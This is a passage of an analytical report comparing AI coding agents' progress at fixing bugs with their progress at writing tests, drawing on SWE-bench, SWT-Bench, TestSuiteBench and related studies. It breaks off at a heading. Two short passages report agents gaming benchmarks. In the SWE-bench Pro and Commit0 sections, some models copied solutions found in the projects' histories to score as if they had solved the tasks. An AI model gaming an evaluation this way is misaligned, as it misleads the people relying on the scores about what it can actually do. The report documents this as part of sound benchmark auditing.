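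About 18 points of the 57-point rise that OpenAI describes are the difference between two runs of the same model, GPT-5. It scored 23.3%, the starting point of the rise, when Scale AI launched the benchmark, and 41.8% in the current table. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* also reports a score of 36.3% for GPT-5 in a rerun with no cost cap and up to 250 turns. Scale limited some of its runs to 50 turns and a fixed cost, which probably explains much of the difference.

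SWE-bench Pro also has many flawed tasks. OpenAI audited the public set and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. An independent audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

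### Wrong changes that pass

The flaws so far have mostly made correct changes fail. Some incorrect changes also pass, because the hidden tests try only some of the possible inputs. Most of these tests only check that existing functions still work. The few that test the new behaviour come with the developers' own fix, and the developers wrote them to check that fix, not to catch every mistake another programmer might make.

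One of the Verified tasks, based on a bug report, is to make `PolyFit` handle missing values. `PolyFit` is a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. An agent's change removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The change passed the developers' test, which has missing values in both lists, but it raises the error when a value is missing only from *x*.

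Yu and colleagues found this fault with UTBoost, a system in which GPT-4o writes additional tests based on the bug report, the existing tests and the project's code. The harness then runs the new tests on the developers' fix and on agents' changes that had already passed, and flags any test that gives different results for the two. Two of the researchers reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

The researchers found that 26 of the 500 Verified tasks had insufficient tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing changes for these tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 were wrong. Across Verified and Lite, the researchers identified 345 wrong changes that the benchmark had counted as passes. They found some of these by repairing the program that reads test results from the logs, which had misread many test names. The repair exposed 79 wrong passes on Verified and 64 on Lite. With both corrections, the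 top score on Verified fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

UTBoost is also evidence about test writing, since GPT-4o's tests found faults that the developers' tests had missed, in tasks that engineers had already reviewed for quality. But the model wrote 61 sets of tests per task, and the developers' fix was available to show the right behaviour, a reference that a developer testing new code doesn't have.

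In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the developers' fix, had it write faulty variants that passed the existing tests, and then had it write tests that rejected those variants. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 changes from the top 30 agents that had passed the existing tests, whereas UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the same changes. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o, but it also had the correct fix and the faulty variants to work from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

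Stricter tests can also reject correct code. In 53 tasks, the SWE-ABS tests required incidental details of the developers' fix, and the researchers had to correct the tests. Leaving those tasks out lowers the number of rejected changes to 1,683. The researchers call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that it is a share of tasks, not the share of correct changes that the tests reject.

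The tests for SWE-bench Pro appear to be no stronger than those for Verified. On 150 Pro tasks, the SWE-ABS tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

A newer model fared no better in an audit reported in *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the Verified tasks. For each pass, another model then searched for a test that the developers' fix passes and Opus's change fails. Counting the changes that failed such a test as failures lowered the score to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the passing changes behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. These changes are not all necessarily wrong, since a bug report may not specify the behaviour on unusual inputs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier, lower estimates of wrong passes, 7.8% and 12.75%. Stricter checking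 probably explains more of the increase than worse code does.

Project maintainers are stricter still, partly because they also judge style. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected the original human fixes. The share they would accept rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the standard error is 5.5 points. With only the leading model of each period included, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points and could easily be chance.

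### Three measures of progress

Suppose a model's score on a coding benchmark rises from 69% to 97%, as it did between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, while the score on an invented test-writing benchmark rises from 30% to 65%. Which has improved more depends on how one measures the change from an old score $p_0$ to a new score $p_1$. There are three common ways:

$$\text{change in percentage points} = 100\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

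$$\text{proportional cut in failures} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

$$\text{change in log-odds} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The odds, $p/(1-p)$, are the number of successes per failure. They are about 2.2 for a model that scores 69% and about 32 for one that scores 97%.

| Benchmark | Old score | New score | Percentage points | Cut in failures | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
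| Coding | 69.0% | 97.0% | 28.0 | 90.3% | 2.68 |
| Test writing (invented) | 30.0% | 65.0% | 35.0 | 50.0% | 1.47 |
| Coding, with a fifth of passes removed | 55.2% | 77.6% | 22.4 | 50.0% | 1.03 |

Test writing has improved more than coding in percentage points, but less by either of the other measures. The ranking reverses because a benchmark that starts at 69% can gain at most 31 points.

The percentage cut in failures understates progress when scores are low. The early rise on SWE-bench from 1.96% to 12.47% cut failures by only 11%, even though agents solved about six times as many tasks. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, so a rise from 3% to 31% counts as much as one from 69% to 97%.

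But log-odds are very sensitive to errors near 100%. Five more failures among 500 tasks would lower the log-odds by 0.05 at a score of 69% and by 0.30 at 97%. Wrong passes matter even more. If a fifth of each coding model's passes are wrong, as the last row of the table assumes, coding falls behind test writing in log-odds and only matches it in the reduction in failures. A fifth is about the share that the SWE-ABS tests rejected, but the true share may differ between the two models, and the invented scores for test writing would need the same check.

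## Writing a test for a reported bug compared with fixing it

SWE-bench tasks can also be used to evaluate test writing. A model reads the bug report and writes a test, which is then checked against the developers' fix. Because the fixing and testing versions use the same projects and bugs, they are good for comparing progress in coding with progress in testing.

### The SWT-Bench task

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts the SWE-bench tasks so that the agent writes tests for a reported bug instead of fixing it. The agent receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The researchers run the agent's tests on that code and again after applying the developers' fix, which the agent never sees. A test reproduces the bug if it is fault-revealing, meaning that it fails before the fix and passes after it.

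One of the tasks comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django can store a short message and show it to the user on the next page, and each message can carry extra tags. According to the bug report, a message whose tags are an empty string comes back from storage with `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, describe an agent that wrote a correct test for this bug. Shortened, it reads:

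```python
message = Message(10, "Here is a message", extra_tags="")
stored = MessageEncoder().encode(message)
restored = MessageDecoder().decode(stored)
assert restored.extra_tags == ""
```

The agent didn't have to work out the expected value by itself. The bug report's title describes the handling of the empty string as incorrect, and its text lists commands that trigger the bug and names the class with the faulty check. In the experiments with planted faults, by contrast, models often had only the faulty code to go by. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that two earlier tools, LIBRO and Issue2Test, failed on this task.

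The main score in SWT-Bench is the success rate. An attempt succeeds if at least one test reveals the fault and no test fails on the fixed code. Weak tests do no harm, but a single invalid or fault-enforcing test spoils the attempt. The second score concerns only the lines that the developers' fix removed or added:

$$\text{change coverage} = \frac{\text{changed lines that the generated tests execute}}{\text{all changed lines that can run}}$$

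Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks because the developers' own tests did not pass reliably on the fixed code, which left 1,983. They ran most of their experiments on Lite, a subset of 276 tasks.

### Results from 2024

GPT-4 succeeded in only 3.6% of the Lite tasks when it answered a single request. Formatting caused many of the failures, since more than half of its answers were not valid changes to a file. With a more forgiving format, in which the model supplies whole functions, 89.5% of the answers were usable and the success rate rose to 9.4%.

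The SWE-Agent harness reached 15.9% with the same model. The researchers had changed little except its instructions, which now asked it to write tests for the issue instead of solving it. Telling the agent to run its tests before submitting them raised the rate to 18.5%, the best result in the study. LIBRO, a tool designed for reproducing bugs, reached 14.1%.

The study also includes an early comparison of the two tasks on the same bugs, using one model and one harness. SWE-Agent with GPT-4 fixed 50 of the 276 bugs (18.1%) and reproduced 44 (15.9%). It did both for seven bugs, close to the eight expected if the two abilities were unrelated, so success at one task did not predict success at the other for the same bug.

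In another experiment, on 172 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-4 a proposed fix along with the bug report. The success rate rose from 8.1% to 10.5%, whether the fix was right or wrong. Telling the model which test file to change helped more, raising the rate to 15.1%. Success rates were also higher for longer bug reports, up to a point. GPT-4's main difficulty in 2024 was apparently navigating the project and its tests.

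### Fixing and testing scores for the same models

The OpenHands Index is a leaderboard suited to tracking both abilities. It runs every model in the OpenHands agent framework on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified for fixing bugs and SWT-Bench for testing (OpenHands, 2026). In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led in both, but only narrowly in fixing. A few months later, Michelini and Neubig, in *The OpenHands Index*, described fixing as competitive, with many models doing well, and Claude as far ahead in testing.

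In a June 2026 snapshot of the index on Hugging Face, the average score over the five benchmarks rose from 60.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 71.9 for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The average doesn't show how much fixing and testing each improved, and the version of the agent framework also changed between the two runs.

*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) also reports a vulnerability in one of the index's benchmarks, Commit0, though it affected neither of the two relevant scores. In Commit0, agents rebuild a program after most of its code has been removed, but they could find the original code in the project's history and copy it. Fixing this cut MiniMax M2.5's Commit0 score from 50.0% to 18.8%, which would lower its five-benchmark average by about six points. Averages from before and after the fix are therefore not comparable.

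MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports separate scores for writing tests and fixing bugs for seven models, including two of its own. It ran SWT-Bench with Claude Code as the harness and averaged four runs. Its main fixing scores for rival models seem to match figures the rivals had announced, so the table uses MiniMax's results with mini-SWE-agent instead. These look plausible because Claude Opus 4.5's fixing score is two points below Vals AI's.

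| Model | Fixing: SWE-bench Verified | Testing: SWT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 69.5% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 32.8% |

Models that fix more bugs also tend to reproduce more, with a correlation of 0.82. The exception is MiniMax M2, which fixes about as many bugs as DeepSeek V3.2 but reproduces only about half as many.

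These data allow three comparisons over time. The first starts from the 2024 results for GPT-4 in SWE-Agent. The other two compare models released about two months apart: Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September 2025) with Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November), and MiniMax M2 (27 October, according to Willison, 2025) with M2.1 (23 December). The last three columns give the measures of progress from the previous section.

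| Models | Task | Old score | New score | Percentage points | Cut in failures | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | Fixing | 18.1% | 74.4% | 56.3 | 69% | 2.58 |
| | Testing | 15.9% | 80.2% | 64.3 | 76% | 3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | Fixing | 70.6% | 74.4% | 3.8 | 13% | 0.19 |
| | Testing | 69.5% | 80.2% | 10.7 | 35% | 0.58 |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.1 | Fixing | 61.0% | 67.0% | 6.0 | 15% | 0.26 |
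| | Testing | 32.8% | 69.3% | 36.5 | 54% | 1.53 |

In all three comparisons, and by every measure, language models improved more at writing tests for reported bugs than at fixing the bugs. But each comparison has a weakness that could explain much of the difference.

The earlier MiniMax model had an unusually low testing score. M2.1 mostly caught up to the testing score you would expect from its fixing score, so its gain is weak evidence about models in general. The result at least doesn't depend on which harness was used for fixing, because the fixing score rose by only 4.6 points with Claude Code, the harness MiniMax used for testing. The two Claude models belong to different product lines, and Opus is larger and more expensive, so the gap between them isn't due only to the time between their releases.

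The set of tasks probably changed in the long comparison. The 2024 scores are for Lite, and MiniMax doesn't specify which subset of SWT-Bench it used. If it used Verified, the tasks were easier. OpenHands with GPT-5-mini reproduced 62.4% of the bugs on Verified and 38.0% on Lite, based on the margins that Zhang and colleagues report. The difference is 1.0 in log-odds, twice testing's 0.49 lead over fixing in the table. Moving to Verified also raises fixing scores, so part of the effect would cancel out. It seems safe to conclude that test writing from bug reports kept pace with fixing up to the end of 2025, but not that it improved faster.

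Testing scores still rose on Lite alone. SWE-Agent with GPT-4 reached 18.5% in 2024. SWT-Bench's leaderboard lists 38.0% for AssertFlip with GPT-4o, and ReProAgent reached 58.4% with GPT-5-mini in 2026. Both the method and the model changed at each step, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed to the rise.

### Microsoft's BC-Bench and consistency between runs

A single success rate doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. Microsoft's *Test Generation* page gives results for BC-Bench, a benchmark in AL, the programming language for Microsoft's Business Central software. The agent, GitHub Copilot, attempts every task five times, and the third column shows the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded.

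| Model | Average success rate (95% interval) | All five runs succeed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.4% (58.6–62.0%) | 37.6% | 469 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.5% (43.4–48.9%) | 20.8% | 169 seconds |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 45.3% (42.6–48.1%) | 20.8% | 155 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 44.0% (40.8–48.5%) | 16.8% | 291 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded five times in a row on 37.6% of the tasks. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, its 60.4% success rate on single runs would give only 8% (0.604⁵). The higher figure means that it solves some tasks reliably and others rarely or never. But 37.6% is still below 60.4%, so a developer who repeats a successful request may not get another working test.

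Claude Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored 14.9 points higher, which is 27% fewer failures and an increase of 0.60 in the log-odds of success. The share of tasks with five successes rose by 16.8 points, so the newer model is also more consistent. But Opus 4.6 took almost three times as long per task, and Microsoft ran it on a later version of the benchmark. OpenAI's two models differ by 1.3 points, well within the intervals.

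The intervals are probably too narrow. All the figures are consistent with a set of 101 tasks, and a sample that small would normally give wider intervals. These intervals seem to cover the variation between runs but not the choice of tasks.

These scores cover only test writing, so they show that it improved but not whether it improved faster than fixing. They also show that the progress in late 2025 and early 2026 extended beyond Python and the SWE-bench projects. Special instructions for writing AL tests added only 2.4 points to Claude Opus 4.6's result, a difference that is again within the intervals.

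### Newer models and other programming languages

More recent results suggest that testing may have fallen behind fixing during 2026. In September, *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) extended the SWT-Bench design to 1,963 tasks in eight programming languages. Its experiments used 340 of them. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, reproduced 65.3% of the bugs overall and 82.5% of those in Python.

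The Python tasks appear to come from SWE-bench Verified, because their number before filtering (500) and the number of projects (12) both match. On the version of those tasks where the model fixes the bug, Vals AI reports 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 80.2% at writing tests in MiniMax's runs. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the log-odds of success therefore rose by about 2.3 for fixing but only 0.15 for testing.

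The testing score for Claude Opus 5 is based on 40 Python tasks, so its 95% interval is roughly 68% to 91%. Even at the top of that interval, the testing score would have risen less than half as much as the fixing score. The two testing scores also come from different research teams, which used different prompts and perhaps different subsets. Fixing scores this close to 100% are doubtful, for the reasons in the previous section. A model that remembers a fix may also remember the developers' tests, since both are in the same public projects, but nobody has measured whether this helps testing as much as fixing.

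DeepSeek V4 Pro may have a larger gap between fixing and testing than Claude Opus 5. Its August version scored 96.4% in fixing on Vals AI's page, almost level with Claude Opus 5. Kusama and colleagues tested what may have been an earlier version, which reproduced only 50% of the Python bugs in its better harness. These models' fixing scores are now too close to the ceiling to separate them, but their testing scores still differ widely.

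The choice of harness also has a large effect on how many bugs a model reproduces. Across all languages, DeepSeek V4 Flash reproduced 11.8% of the bugs with the MSWE-agent harness and 55.3% with MOpenHands. With MOpenHands, the four models in the experiment ranged only from 47.4% to 57.9%. Kusama and colleagues suggest that MOpenHands does better because its agents can run general commands and revise their work. Someone comparing model generations with MSWE-agent could therefore mistake a poor fit with the harness for a lack of testing ability.

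#### Results outside Python

Python was the only language with an above-average success rate in all 12 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 52.5% of the C++ bugs and 50.0% of the Java bugs, about 30 points below its Python result. The C++ result may be partly due to the tasks themselves, because the developers' changes to the tests average 294 lines in C++, compared with 24 in Python.

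Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, found a similar gap. Their research group had earlier built TDD-Bench Verified, a Python benchmark with the same fail-to-pass rule as SWT-Bench. It filters tasks more strictly and runs only the relevant tests, while SWT-Bench may run whole test files, but models perform similarly on both benchmarks. The new benchmark, TDD-Bench-Java, has 250 tasks. The group's test generator, e-Otter++, succeeded on 43.6% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2. In MiniMax's runs on Python, the same models scored 69.5% and 80.7%, though in a different harness.

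Java tests are harder to set up than Python tests. A Java test has to compile, and it can fail to compile just because it is in the wrong package, Java's unit for grouping code. About 15% of the Java tasks need a new test file, compared with under 1% in the Python benchmark. In the company code that Ahmed and Shinnar also examined, most tests were in new files, so results from the popular Python projects may overstate performance on ordinary commercial work.

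### Why reproduction tests fail

Without the fix, a developer can't tell whether a failing test reproduces the bug or is itself wrong. The next table shows how often attempts included a failing test and how often they reproduced the bug. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Agent and model | Some test fails before the fix | Bug reproduced | Reproduced, as a share of attempts with a failing test |
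|---|---|---|---|
| LIBRO, GPT-4 | 60.1% | 14.1% | 23% |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4 | 48.2% | 15.9% | 33% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1% | 56.5% | 67% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 65.3% | 73% |

In 2024, a failing test usually did not reproduce the reported bug. With the best model of 2026, nearly three in four attempts with a failing test reproduced it. The two newer results include difficult languages such as C++, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the improvement.

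Claude Opus 5 also wrote at least one fault-revealing test in 79.4% of the tasks. Its success rate was lower, at 65.3%, because in 14.1% of the tasks it wrote a fault-revealing test along with another that failed on the fixed code. A developer could still use the fault-revealing test, but would first have to work out which of the two tests is correct.

For a closer look at the causes, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, sorted 435 failed attempts by hand. The attempts came from two tools, OpenHands and AssertFlip, each with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Two researchers labelled each failure and a third settled disagreements. They grouped the failures into three classes:

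- Mechanical failures have little to do with the bug. In one case the agent explored the project, wrote a task list and never produced a test. In another, the test environment rejected a command-line option before any test ran.
- Misimplementations are tests that aim at the right bug but use the wrong input, check the wrong value or never trigger the fault. One test for Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, checked only whether a list was empty.
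- Requirement misunderstandings are tests that get the intended behaviour wrong, for example by overlooking a special case or a condition in the bug report.

The first two classes were the most common. The models more often failed to build a working test than to understand what the code should do, which fits with how much information the bug report contains. The stronger model, GPT-5-mini, made fewer errors from a lack of technical knowledge or of context about the problem.

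Both models in this study are small, and their failure counts may not be directly comparable. If a model produced no test that the benchmark could run, the researchers might never see that failure. A better model can therefore have more recorded failures because it submits more tests.

Filippelli and colleagues also tried again with advice on the type of failure added to the bug report, and seven of 11 attempts produced a better test. The sample is tiny, and the advice came from a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, which a developer may not be able to make before the bug is fixed. Some tests might also have improved on a second attempt without advice.

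Because failing tests are difficult to write, AssertFlip first has the model write a test that passes on the faulty code, and so records the wrong behaviour as correct. It then reverses the assertion. For the Django bug, the first version would assert that the tags come back as `None`, and the reversed version would assert that they don't. This uses the same tendency that produces fault-enforcing tests elsewhere, but it works only because the bug report has already established that the behaviour is wrong.

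Kusama and colleagues found that agents sometimes lose sight of the reported behaviour as they revise a test over several rounds. Agents also miss setup steps that the project's developers take for granted. Such problems occurred across languages, while others came from the testing conventions of particular languages and projects.

### Using the tests to check a fix

A reproduction test is most useful if it can distinguish a correct fix from a wrong one. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-Agent write both fixes and tests, and kept a fix only if it passed the generated tests. Precision, the share of kept fixes that were correct, more than doubled to 47.8%. But recall was only 20%, so the filter rejected four of every five correct fixes.

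The numbers behind this result are small. SWE-Agent fixed 50 bugs in total, so the filter kept roughly ten correct fixes out of about twenty. Stronger models might do much better, since their tests reproduce far more bugs. More recently, Zhang and colleagues added ReProAgent's tests to SWE-Agent's repair process, and the number of fixed bugs on Lite rose modestly, from 143 to 153. The tests cost about $0.14 per bug.

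A successful reproduction test can still pass on a wrong fix, because the benchmark checks the test against only the original code and the developers' fix. Suppose an agent repairs the Django bug by turning every missing value into an empty string when a message is read from storage. ReProAgent's test passes because the empty string is preserved. But a message that never had any tags should come back with `None`, and it now comes back with an empty string instead.

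One more assertion would catch this mistake:

```python
message = Message(10, "Here is a message")
stored = MessageEncoder().encode(message)
restored = MessageDecoder().decode(stored)
assert restored.extra_tags is None
```

SWT-Bench gives an agent no credit for a test that passes both before and after the developers' fix, because such a test doesn't reproduce the bug. A high score is good evidence that a model can turn a bug report into a test for that bug, but a developer who wants to know whether a fix has broken something nearby also needs tests that the benchmark doesn't reward.

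## Testing a program compared with building it from the same specification

An agent that builds a new program has only a description to work from, whereas fixing or reproducing a reported bug starts from an existing program. The agent's tests therefore have to cover the whole description instead of one bug. In TestSuiteBench (October 2026), Egashira and colleagues gave coding agents the specification of an entire application. In one run, the agent wrote a test suite for the application, and in another it wrote the application itself.

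### How the specifications and mutants are made

The benchmark covers 165 open-source command-line applications in Rust, Go, C and C++, including the search tool ripgrep and the database SQLite. The median application has about 7,000 lines of code, and the largest has 1.6 million. The applications come from ProgramBench, an earlier benchmark in which agents can run a program but must rebuild it without seeing its code. ProgramBench also supplies a reference test suite for each application, which a coding agent wrote from the project's own tests and the program's observed output. Egashira and colleagues removed tests that were unreliable or needed the internet, which left a median of 679 tests per application.

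The researchers found that the projects' own documentation lacked the detail needed to write tests, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a specification from each reference suite, covering every behaviour the suite checks. They then improved the drafts in a loop. Agents built a program and a test suite from the draft, and an agent decided whether each failure came from a mistake by the builder or tester, or from a gap or contradiction in the draft. Another agent then corrected the draft. The loop stopped once fewer than 5% of generated test failures were attributed to the specification. The median specification has 5,635 words in 23 sections.

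For each section, an algorithm picks up to six reference tests, preferring those that concern few other sections. For each test, an agent plants a fault in the application that should make only that test fail. The researchers keep the best three faults per section and have an agent narrow them further. They drop a fault if the intended test doesn't detect it, or if more than 20% of the other tests do.

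This left 12,130 mutants, about 74 per application, and exactly one reference test kills each of 73% of them. An agent could meet that standard by copying the test's input into the fault. One early mutant of `hostctl`, a tool that manages host names, failed only if the user added the three domains named in the test. The researchers therefore told the agents to change the program's logic instead. The new mutant for that test keeps only the first of three domains, whatever their names.

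### The results

The table gives the scores for six models. The fourth column shows how many reference tests each model's own program passes. Cost and time are averages per test suite.

| Model | Mutation score | Validity rate | Reference tests passed by own program | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 | 37.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 | 12.4 |
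| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 | 4.0 |

Nearly all of Opus 5's tests are correct, but together they miss almost half of the planted faults. The models' results differ partly because their test suites differ in size. Sol's suites are about 80% smaller than the reference suites, while Opus 5's are 9% smaller.

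Sol's expected values are mostly right, but its test suites lack the inputs needed to expose faults. When Egashira and colleagues also gave Sol the reference program, so that it could run any input and see the output, its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments with faulty code, by contrast, the expected values seemed to be the weak point.

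Longer reasoning helps more than combining suites from different models. Sol's mutation score rose from 31.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at the highest, while the cost per application rose from $0.45 to about $2.40. Opus 5's suites alone killed 54% of all mutants (slightly below its score in the table, probably because the table averages over applications). Adding the suites by Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%, so 41% of the mutants survived the combined suites.

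Some agents built their own version of the program while writing tests, so they could run the tests on it. Opus 5 did this for 149 of the 165 applications, and for 33 it also made mutants without being asked. This may contribute to its high score, but Sol did almost none of this and still scored higher than DeepSeek, which built programs for 58 applications.

These scores also depend on unusually detailed specifications. For 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, the researchers gave Sol that documentation instead of the specifications. It wrote 40% fewer tests, and its mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because no tester can check behaviour that the documentation omits.

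### Two mutants of ast-grep

The tool ast-grep searches code by its structure, and according to its specification the `run` command accepts several paths. One mutant ignores every path after the first. In simplified form, the models' tests ran these commands:

```
ast-grep run --pattern PATTERN a.js          # Sol: one file
ast-grep run --pattern PATTERN a.js b.js     # Opus 5: two files
```

Sol's test passes on the mutant, while Opus 5's test fails because the matches from `b.js` are missing. Egashira and colleagues describe this as a common pattern, in which test suites check the main function but omit special cases and combinations of inputs.

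The tool can also produce completion scripts, which let a command shell finish a half-typed command. Each shell needs its own kind of script. Another mutant returns the Zsh shell's script when the user asks for the Elvish one. Opus 5's test requests the Elvish script but checks only that it is long and mentions the tool's commands. The Zsh script meets both conditions, so the mutant survives. Sol never checked a generated Elvish script.

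### Whether agents can verify what they build

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The two ast-grep mutants support the narrower claim that agents leave documented behaviour untested even when they have plenty of time and money. The gap between 91.8% and 55.5% does not measure how much better Opus 5 is at building than at testing, because the two percentages count different things.

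A program's pass rate counts all reference tests equally, including the many that check ordinary behaviour. The mutation score counts only faults that nearly all of the reference tests miss. In a suite of 679 tests, a typical mutant fails about two, a pass rate of 99.7%, while a program with Opus 5's average pass rate would fail about 56. Measured by pass rate, the mutants are much better than any program the agents wrote.

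A suite that misses half of such subtle faults might still catch many faults in a program that fails 56 tests. Running each agent's tests on that agent's own program would show directly how many of the program's mistakes the tests expose, but the published results don't include this comparison.

The mutation score is also a strict measure. The reference suites score 100% only because the researchers made the mutants from them. Deleting a random half of the reference tests would leave a suite that kills only half of the mutants that depend on a single test, and the total score would drop to roughly 60%, not far above Opus 5's. There are no scores for suites that people wrote from the same specifications, so nobody knows how well a good human tester would do.

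Some of the mutants require a very specific test. One makes ast-grep miss `await` expressions in JavaScript, but only when the user gives no path and the tool searches the current folder. Opus 5 tested `await` in Python and other patterns in JavaScript, each time on a named file, so its tests did not catch this mutant.

Building also has an advantage over testing however the two are scored. A programmer who writes a loop over all paths has handled any number of files without considering each case, while a tester has to think of trying more than one. The specification also helps the builder, because the researchers wrote it to cover everything in the reference suite and corrected it where trial programs failed.

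Sol wrote and refined the specifications and mutants. It apparently also wrote the trial programs and tests used in the refinement loop, so the specifications became clearer wherever Sol had misread them. This could give Sol an advantage over the other models at both tasks.

### Progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

TestSuiteBench is still useful for comparing progress because the difference in difficulty between its two tasks is the same for each model. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 and Astra in September. The table applies the three measures of progress from the section on SWE-bench.

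| Task | Sol | Astra | Percentage points | Cut in failures | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: mutants killed | 37.7% | 50.1% | 12.4 | 20% | 0.51 |
| Building: reference tests passed | 86.9% | 92.7% | 5.8 | 44% | 0.65 |

Testing improved twice as much as building in percentage points. But the share of surviving mutants fell by only a fifth, while the share of failed reference tests fell by almost half. In log-odds, the two gains differ by 0.14, which is too small to rely on with 165 applications and no published margins of error. If Sol had an advantage from working on the benchmark, both gains are understated, and it isn't clear which is understated more.

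Much of the gain in testing may come from extra work. At default settings, Astra's suites cost more than twice as much as Sol's. At Sol's highest reasoning setting, its suites cost slightly more than Astra's and killed 46.5% of the mutants. At roughly equal cost, the newer model, Astra, gains only 3.6 points, or 0.14 in log-odds. Egashira and colleagues give no score for programs that Sol built at that setting, so the gain in building can't be corrected in the same way.

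### Luu's experiments with testing instructions

A stronger test suite is useful to a coding agent mainly if it leads to a better program. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the programmer Dan Luu examined whether telling an agent how to test improves the program it writes. In the task, which came from Luu's earlier comparison of programming languages, the agent reads the public standard for Zstd, a compression format, and writes a decoder for it. The agent has no internet access and never sees the tests used to grade its decoder.

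Luu gave GPT-5.6 Sol 30 versions of this task. One had no instructions about testing. Others named a technique, such as test-driven development (write a failing test, then just enough code to pass it, and repeat), or a particular tool. Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort, for about 4,800 runs in total.

No version clearly beat the one without instructions, which did well above average. Test-driven development did worse than average, as Luu had predicted with 55% confidence, even though it roughly doubled the number of tests. Asking for ordinary tests in Rust's built-in framework at medium effort also roughly doubled the number of tests, and again did not improve correctness.

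Luu reviewed the agents' work and found that most of the extra tests were of little use. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, which the decoder must reassemble in order. Agents often tested this with four identical streams, so a decoder that mixed them up would still pass. Another common mistake was reading a sequence of bits in the wrong direction, and some agents tested for it with a sequence that is the same in both directions.

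Agents told to use a more powerful testing technique rarely used it properly. Those told to use fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs, mostly sent random bytes that the decoder rejected at once. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs generated random inputs with a valid structure, and half of those found real bugs. Agents told to use mutation testing hardly ever did. Luu's own short set of instructions scored highest. It told agents to list likely mistakes before coding and to choose inputs on which a mistaken version would give a different result. But the agents ignored parts of it. One correctly identified the direction of the bits as a risk, then tested it with a symmetrical sequence, which is the same in both directions.

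Small differences between the versions mean little, even with this many runs. The instruction "make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no instruction, which Luu attributes to chance. Luu also found that agents that followed one popular file of testing instructions had below-average results. The file's overall results looked good because the seven agents that never opened it all produced perfect programs.

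#### The second evaluation

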